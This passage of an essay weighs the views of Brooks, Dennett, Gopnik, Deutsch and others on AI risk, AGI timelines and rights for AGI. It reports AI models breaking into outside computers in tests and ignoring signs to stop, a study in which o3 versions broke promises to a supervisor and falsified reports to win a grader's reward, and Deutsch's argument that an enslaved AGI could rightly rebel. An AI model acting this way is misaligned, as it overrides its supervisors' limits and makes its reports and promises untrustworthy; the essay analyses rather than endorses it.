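Two members of the audience defended the metaphor. The psychologist Alison Gopnik said it had won because it predicts well, and that anyone who treated a four-year-old as an analogue system would fail to predict the child's behaviour. The philosopher David Chalmers thought Brooks defined computation too narrowly, since it includes parallel, quantum and continuous kinds. He saw no conflict between computation and adaptation, since machine learning is arguably a form of adaptive computation. Brooks replied that computation might be a good model of only some aspects of the mind,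 and admitted that he had no replacement. Chalmers's objection seems right to me in the case of the flatworms, because a program can also learn to cope with crossed wires.

Even if Brooks is right about brains, we can conclude little about whether AI is dangerous. Russell's argument applies to any machine that is good at achieving objectives, whether or not it works like a brain. Brooks's critique matters more for predicting when AGI will arrive. Anyone who expects AGI soon because computers are about to match the brain's processing power is assuming that processing power is what counts. Forecasts based on what AI systems can already do don't depend on that assumption.

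### Brooks's forecasts

Brooks argued about timing more directly in an October 2017 essay in MIT Technology Review on seven common errors in predictions about AI. His list begins with a rule he takes from Roy Amara, that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. In a passage quoted in Decision Management Community's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, he wrote that almost all innovations in robotics and AI take far longer to reach wide use than people imagine. In another, which appears in Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017), he included an AI that has different values from ours and tries to destroy us among the "things that are not going to happen". Amara's rule gives him less support here than he suggests, since half of it is a reason not to be complacent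 about the long run.

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a set of dated forecasts, which he has promised to score every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concluded that they had held up well, though he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he declared seven more of them correct ahead of time or settled, which left nineteen open.

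| Forecast from 2018 | Date given | Brooks's verdict by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Right, but he didn't foresee that it would be large language models |
| A conversational agent with long-term context, in use | 2025 | Too optimistic |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Right, called early |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | Not before 2028 | Right, called early |
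| A robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

Few people in AI have let their forecasts be checked this way, and Brooks's forecasts about robots and cars look good. He is especially alert to hidden human help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis blocked junctions because a backlog built up in their requests for staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. But Brooks scores his own forecasts, and in many of them he predicts only that something will not happen before a certain year, so they can't fail if it never happens.

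Brooks predicts that robot hands will remain "pathetic" compared with human ones beyond 2036. If he is right, an AI that took control of factories and power stations would need human workers for at least another decade. This supports Pinker's point about AI's dependence on people, at least for an AI that couldn't persuade them to help.

Software spreads more easily, but Brooks expects it to be slow too. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) estimates that research ideas need ten to twenty years to mature, that software typically takes at least twenty years to reach mass use, and that technologies need more than fifty years of wide use to reshape the economy. Hype moves much faster, and he notes that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, went from featuring in none of the AI advertisements on San Francisco's buses to nearly all of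 them in about a year. When a reader suggested that generative AI was shortening these cycles, Brooks called this the usual mistake of thinking that "this time is different".

History supports his skepticism about promises of a new economy within two years. But a technology can be dangerous long before most people use it. The attackers in the British agency's report adopted AI within months, and a laboratory could build a system it can't control while most businesses are still deciding whether to buy the previous one.

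### Dennett's case for tools

In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, a magazine version of his essay, Dennett (2019) starts with how people come to depend on technology. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but primates lived largely on fruit and lost the ability, so they now have to get it from food. Similarly, people give up a little for a convenient new tool and later find that they can't manage without it. Dennett expects this to happen with AI, if it hasn't already.

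Dennett argues that current AI is a tool, not an agent. It extracts patterns from what people have produced, but it can't reflect on its own goals or be "moved by reasons", a phrase he takes from Kant. An agent in this sense can hear a good argument against what it is doing and stop because of it. Dennett writes that machines do not "(yet)" have the capacities this requires, and he wants it to stay that way.

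The danger therefore comes from people. Dennett repeats Wiener's warning that some people will use machines to control the rest, and adds that AI can forge recordings so well that photographs and tapes will stop being evidence. He also fears that people will trust AI because it seems to understand them. In the longer manuscript on Epstein Exposed, he traces this mistake to Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Turing assumed that only a conscious, intelligent agent could pass. He didn't foresee that a computer could find patterns in an enormous record of human conversation and use them to produce convincing replies without understanding them. Dennett still defends the test, but only with a judge resourceful enough to invent questions unlike anything in the record.

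Dennett wants to make it harder to fool people with AI. He calls humanlike touches in AI products "false advertising" and wants people to condemn them. He argues that anyone who encourages people to trust a system more than it deserves should be morally and legally accountable. He would license the operators of powerful systems, as governments license pharmacists and crane operators. To get a licence, an operator would have to pass a reversed Turing test by finding the gaps in a system's abilities. He also expects insurers to press manufacturers to search for flaws and disclose them.

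Dennett turns last to machines that really would be conscious agents. He thinks they are possible in principle, because he believes human beings are themselves made of tiny robots, down to the proteins in their cells. But he sees no need for them, since the world already has plenty of conscious agents, and he argues that nobody could hold them to a promise because punishment would mean little to them. He also dismissed stories of enslavement by AI, and in *The Singularity* (Dennett, 2015) he compared the idea of a machine takeover to an urban legend, with a scrap of scientific plausibility and a delicious punch line.

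Dennett died in April 2024. Most of the experts at a symposium in his honour the following year agreed that conscious AI would not be a good thing, according to Tufts Now's *Can AI Be Conscious?* (2025).

### Tools that pursue goals

Companies have since built many systems that are hard to describe as mere tools. Claude patched bugs and wrote the proofs itself, in addition to advising programmers on verification. The models that broke into real computers during the 2026 security tests kept pursuing their tasks despite evidence that they should stop.

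Dennett could reply that these systems are still tools, because people gave them their tasks, and a system that carries on despite a good reason to stop is a poor example of something moved by reasons. This is a fair defence of his definition, but it makes the definition much less reassuring. The case for catastrophe requires a machine that pursues a goal effectively, but the machine need not be conscious or able to judge whether the goal is worth pursuing. A machine that can't make that judgment may be more dangerous than one that can.

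Dennett's own philosophy also makes it hard to separate tools from agents. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he argued that a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing them to it. Engineers often have to predict what an AI agent will do by asking what it is trying to achieve, so by Dennett's standard the agent has goals, even if its makers call it a tool.

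"Tools, not colleagues" is still defensible advice, and a company could sell only systems that answer questions. But Dennett's remark about vitamin C suggests why few will. A program that finishes a job is more useful than one that explains how to do it, and once some firms delegate their work, their competitors will find it hard not to. Licensing would help in hospitals and banks, which already answer to regulators and insurers, but it would do little to stop attackers who download open models or buy stolen access.

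### Children, brains and understanding

Gopnik thinks AI is much further from human intelligence than the excitement about it suggests. Her essay, published in Smithsonian magazine as *Will A.I. Ever Be Smarter Than a Four-Year-Old?*, describes two kinds of learning, both of which children use: bottom-up learning, which finds patterns in huge amounts of data, and top-down learning, which tests hypotheses against a few examples. In her laboratory, eighteen-month-olds saw a box light up when someone put two matching blocks on it, but not two different ones. After one or two demonstrations, they worked out that the blocks had to match and applied the rule to new shapes. Children also experiment and judge whom to believe, while the AI of 2019 passively absorbed data. She found little basis for either apocalyptic or utopian visions of AI, and thought "natural stupidity" could do far more harm.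 By 2025, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), she regarded AI as a cultural technology rather than a form of intelligence.

Her claim that the best AI can't compete with an average four-year-old now needs qualification. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) tested eighteen models on 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Models show the same weakness on other tests. The best score on visual reasoning in *HumanSightBench* (2026) was 50 per cent. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) documents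 models that misjudge which way a person is facing or mistake objects that overlap in a picture for objects that line up in space.

These results support Gopnik's view that things easy for people can be hard for machines, but the performance gap is now small on many questions. They don't test her main claim, which is about how much children learn from very little. They are also weak evidence about danger, since a model that miscounts the objects in a photograph may still be very good at breaking into computers.

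The structural biologist Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate who was then president of the Royal Society, also doubts that AGI is near. In his essay in the manuscript on Epstein Exposed, he says the hype about it smacks of science fiction, partly because scientists don't yet understand how a brain remembers a phone number. This is weak evidence, because engineers may not need to understand the brain to match what it does. Ramakrishnan describes AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go without human games and became stronger than the version trained on them. He worries more that researchers may come to accept results only because a machine produced them, including theorems whose proofs no human can follow. Proof-checking software can now confirm that such a theorem is true, but it can't give anyone the understanding that Ramakrishnan fears losing.

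## Deutsch: artificial general intelligence as a person

Dennett wanted engineers to build only tools, but David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation, hopes they will one day build a program that can disobey them. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch argues that such a program would be a person and that its makers would wrong it by training it to obey. He thinks the safest way to live with it is to give it full rights.

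### What counts as thinking

Deutsch reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanatory knowledge, an understanding of why something is so. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he says that a thinker guesses at an explanation, looks for faults in it and tries to replace it with a better one. Deutsch says that Bayesian updating, the standard rule for adjusting confidence in a hypothesis as evidence comes in, cannot create explanatory knowledge alone, because it can only be used to compare existing hypotheses.

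Thinking in this sense also happens outside science. Someone who watches a neighbour cut a groove in wood and gather dry kindling has to guess what each action is for before he can make a fire himself. Deutsch believes people learn language the same way. He concludes that anything that thinks, biological or artificial, must do it by conjecture and criticism. He thinks nobody could understand such a being without concepts like culture, disobedience and morality, so he calls all thinkers people.

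Deutsch uses chess to illustrate how far he thinks present AI is from this. A chess program searches a tree of possible continuations for one that ends in checkmate or, failing that, a draw. The tree is far too big to search completely, and he says every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the search more narrowly to promising branches. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could refuse to play, pass up a win for a more interesting position, or invent another game. A chess program cannot consider these options, because its designers made it good at chess by excluding them.

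If Deutsch is right, engineers who want to build an AGI will have to give up the method of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it, because making programs better at set tasks will not produce one. He calls the kind of program they need a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application", or DATA.

### Prehistoric obedience

Deutsch bases his case against reward and punishment largely on prehistory. Our ancestors made clothes and campfires before modern humans evolved, so by his definition they could think. Yet for hundreds of thousands of years they invented almost nothing. He infers that thinking evolved because it helped people preserve their culture's knowledge, and that the cultures that lasted were those whose members copied them faithfully. In his account, this required adults to train children out of wanting anything new. By the time they grew up, he writes, people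 "had in effect been reduced to AIs", with no aim except to avoid punishments and get rewards.

Deutsch expects a stream of external rewards and punishments to be "poison" to an AGI, as it is to human creativity. He considers building an AGI that could not help playing chess as immoral as raising a child without the capacity to choose a path in life.

The history is speculative. Stone tools show that change was slow, but they can't show how adults treated children, and small, scattered groups might have progressed slowly anyway. Deutsch replies that population has never been the biggest factor, citing ancient Athens, which outdid the rest of the world. The analogy with machines is also doubtful. Deutsch's prehistoric children wanted their rewards and dreaded their punishments, but in machine learning a reward is a number that the training software uses to adjust the program, and the program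 need not want it or even represent it.

### Rights as a safety measure

Deutsch thinks AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are", and expects some to be criminals. He thinks an enslaved AGI would be morally entitled to rebel, and that sooner or later some would. In Walker's late 2023 podcast *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he called a slave revolt the most plausible way for an AI doom to happen.

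Deutsch's remedy is to give AGIs full human rights and the same place in the culture as everyone else, because members of an open society have no inherent tendency to violence. He told Pinker that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society. But that rate is tolerable only because one dangerous person can usually do limited harm. An AGI that could think much faster than those around it, or run many copies of itself, might do far more harm.

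Deutsch also argues that creativity itself offers protection, because a mind forced to pursue a single goal becomes worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. He therefore does not fear Nick Bostrom's imagined AI that turns the planet into paper clips. He expects a botched AGI to stagnate, as prehistoric cultures did.

He also answers Dennett, who had argued that robots, "like Superman", would be too invulnerable to make a credible promise, because prison or dismantling would hardly frighten a robot that had a backup. Deutsch replies that running a copy of itself leaves an AGI with less, since it has to share its possessions with the copy, including the hardware. A court could also fine the AGI and so reduce the resources it can use. He compares an AGI that relies on a backup to escape the consequences of a crime to a gang boss who sends minions to take the blame, a problem the law already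 has ways of handling.

Fines would deter an AGI that pays for its own computers and that a court can identify. They would do little to deter one that runs on stolen machines, and AI models have already broken into outside systems during tests. Deutsch's other, deeper reply is that fear of punishment is not the main reason people keep promises, and that society could not work if it were. That is true of most people, but it answers Dennett only if an upbringing would give an AGI a conscience as reliably as it gives a child one.

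### Could an AGI outthink us?

Tegmark compares people facing a superintelligence to ants in the way of a dam. Deutsch rejects such comparisons because of computational universality, the property that lets one general-purpose computer emulate any other, given enough time and memory. His argument runs as follows:

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. A universal computer can carry out any computation that another computer can, given enough time and memory.
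3. The human brain is a universal computer.
4. People can therefore think anything an AGI can think, subject only to limits of speed and memory.
5. Technology can remove any difference in speed and memory.

Premise 4 does not follow from universality alone, because a clerk with enough paper and time could carry out every step of an AGI's program by hand without understanding any of it. Deutsch therefore also relies on his claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans are "universal explainers", able to understand any explanation that another mind could.

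Even if they are, our safety would depend on premise 5. An AGI that thinks a million times faster than a person would do about 114 years' worth of thinking in an hour. If it were only a thousand times faster, it would do six weeks' worth. In Patel's *David Deutsch*, an interview from 2022, Deutsch said that people could use the same technology to make their own thinking just as fast. But an AGI is already software, so its owner could move it to a faster computer as soon as one was available. Nobody can do that with a brain, and people could lose control while they were still working out how. Deutsch agrees with Pinker that the need for experiments would slow such a machine down. That would limit what it could discover in an hour, but it could still do 114 years' worth of planning.

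The mathematician Olle Häggström made a similar objection in his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016). He argued that people have many shortcomings now, whatever they might understand in principle, and that nothing in Deutsch's theory rules out robots with the military power to exterminate them. In the comments on *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (Häggström, 2022), he added that by Deutsch's reasoning he could not lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen, because he too is a universal explainer. A commenter protested that Deutsch had never argued that robots could not wipe out humanity. The protest is fair, since Deutsch says AGIs could be dangerous, but the chess example still shows the gap in his argument. Universality implies that Häggström could learn what Carlsen knows, but not that he could do so before the game ended.

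The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputes Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers. In an essay against Deutsch, he argues that the theory can't explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid. When they met, Patel cited a survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of Americans were at the lowest level of literacy, unable to total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, apart from people with brain defects. He said the rest differ in their "software", the ideas and interests they have acquired, like a man who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn.

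Patel then pointed out that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that adults might unknowingly respond to some unmeasured trait that the twins share. That is possible, but he could not say what the trait was, and an inherited difference in ability is a simpler explanation. He had a better answer to Patel's example of a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping on the handle. He attributed the behavior to a very sophisticated program in the cat's genes, which would lead the next cat to do the same thing in the same circumstances, and added that even the most sophisticated cat can't tell a story.

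If Patel is right about people, Deutsch's argument is less reassuring. People, despite their similar brains, would differ greatly in what they can learn in a lifetime, and a machine with very different hardware could differ from all of them even more.

### Creativity and obedience

Pinker shares Deutsch's doubts about a runaway superintelligence, but the two disagree about general intelligence. On Walker's podcast, Pinker, who sees intelligence as a set of specialised skills, thought a single system for everything made as little sense as a single machine that flies the Atlantic and performs brain surgery. Deutsch replied that manufacturers once built circuits that could only run washing machines, but now it is cheaper to program a general-purpose chip. Pinker said nobody would play a modern video game on that chip. Deutsch agreed that some hardware would stay specialised, but expected the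 underlying computation to become general. The success of general-purpose language models since then favours Deutsch on this point.

Deutsch and Pinker disagreed more sharply about goals. "If we want it to be creative, then it can't be obedient," Deutsch said. In 1900 nobody would have guessed that uranium could supply electricity, so a machine unable to think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Pinker accepted that a creative machine might need unlimited access to ideas, but asked why it would also need unlimited freedom to choose its goals, since a machine set to find a cure needn't want to get up and walk around.

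Deutsch answered that a creative system has to decide which path to pursue, such as steam or solar energy, and will reach a dead end unless it can revise its values. This is a good reason to let a machine change its intermediate aims, but it doesn't show that the machine must also be free to stop looking for a source of electricity.

### New mathematics from trained machines

AI systems have since begun to solve problems that people had failed to solve for decades, which gives some evidence on this dispute. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports a 2025 exchange in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a test. A future GPT-8 would have to solve quantum gravity and explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch said this would convince him that it was generally intelligent. He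 added that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", so a correct answer alone would not be enough.

In December 2026 Anthropic's Claude settled the invariant subspace problem. When a ball spins, its axis stays where it is, so the axis is called an invariant subspace of the rotation. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional counterpart of ordinary space, maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), Claude's five-page paper constructs an operator that does not. An internal research model found the proof on 14 November, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and worked with Claude on the writing. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample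 to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the formal version, ran it through three proof checkers and confirmed that it states the Hilbert-space problem.

According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Claude built on a construction it read on 5 November. The construction came from an OpenAI result on a more modest question, about subspaces that stay in place under every operator that commutes with the original one. (Two operators commute if the order in which they act makes no difference.) OpenAI had separated the blocks of its operator with projections that commute with it. Each of those projections picks out an invariant subspace, so the construction could not settle the older problem. Claude instead linked copies of the same block by small perturbations.

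This looks very much like conjecture and criticism. Claude changed the part of an existing idea that kept it from working, which gave mathematicians knowledge nobody had before. Yet companies make such models by training them on measurable objectives, the method Deutsch said programmers would have to drop.

Deutsch could reply that this is chess on a grander scale. Mathematicians posed the problem long before Claude existed, and a proof, like a checkmate, either meets a fixed standard or fails. The same is true of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof took up more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge released millions of lines of code in the proof-checking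 language Lean to verify it. Neither result required a machine to decide which questions were worth asking. Anthropic did publish Claude's explanation of how it reached an earlier result on the Riemann zeta function. That meets part of Altman's test, but a model's account of its own reasoning may not be accurate, and it doesn't show that the model chose the problem for reasons of its own.

This reply saves Deutsch's definition of a person, but it weakens his argument about safety. He had said that a system with a fixed goal would run into dead ends because hard problems need unforeseeable ideas. In mathematics, at least, a machine can now find such ideas while pursuing a fixed goal, as Pinker thought possible. A machine that is not a person might therefore be creative enough to get around obstacles people set for it. In 2023 Deutsch compared AGI safety research to research on the safety of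 starships, since nobody knows how either will work. But machines that fall short of his definition already exist, and people need to make them safe before anyone has a theory of persons.

### What reward teaches

Deutsch's worry about reward has more support. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents, from which some copies learned that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and others learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although using it would help complete a coding task.

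| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The model's beliefs about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task that gave the models an incentive to falsify reports. Later versions also followed the grader's preferences more often on trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. When the documents instead described conflicts between users and OpenAI's leaders, the models' choices changed much less over the training run.

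These models resemble Deutsch's prehistoric adults in one respect, because their honesty came to depend heavily on what they expected a judge to reward. The late version's broken promises also support Dennett's doubts about trusting a machine's word. But the study does not test whether reward destroys creativity, or whether training a model this way wrongs it. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested, mostly coding, because a model may seek reward in one setting but not in another.

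### Who should have rights?

Deutsch would not give rights to today's AI. He writes that giving Siri humiliating tasks may be weird but doesn't harm it, and he told Pinker that shutting down ChatGPT was not murder, because he didn't consider it creative. But he thinks an AGI would be different, and on Walker's podcast he said it would inevitably have feelings, since the brain does nothing but compute. Pinker thought nobody could know whether it had feelings, because a machine might behave exactly like a person and still have "no one home".

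Some companies are less sure than Deutsch about current models. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, and in October 2026 it announced a ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards them, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models*. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. He called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (December 2026).

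Deutsch and Suleyman both fear machines that turn against people, but they recommend opposite precautions. Deutsch thinks an AGI will rebel if we deny that its interests count, while Suleyman thinks a model will resist us if we teach it that its interests count. Deutsch could be right about a being that has welfare, and Suleyman about software that only talks about having it.

Deutsch offers no reliable test for telling an AGI from other AI programs. He points out that Turing's test needs a judge who can think, and he jokes that a school examination in disobedience would have to give extra credit for not turning up. He expects that we will know an AGI when we see one. If he is wrong, people could enslave a person without noticing, or give legal protection to a dangerous program that feels nothing.
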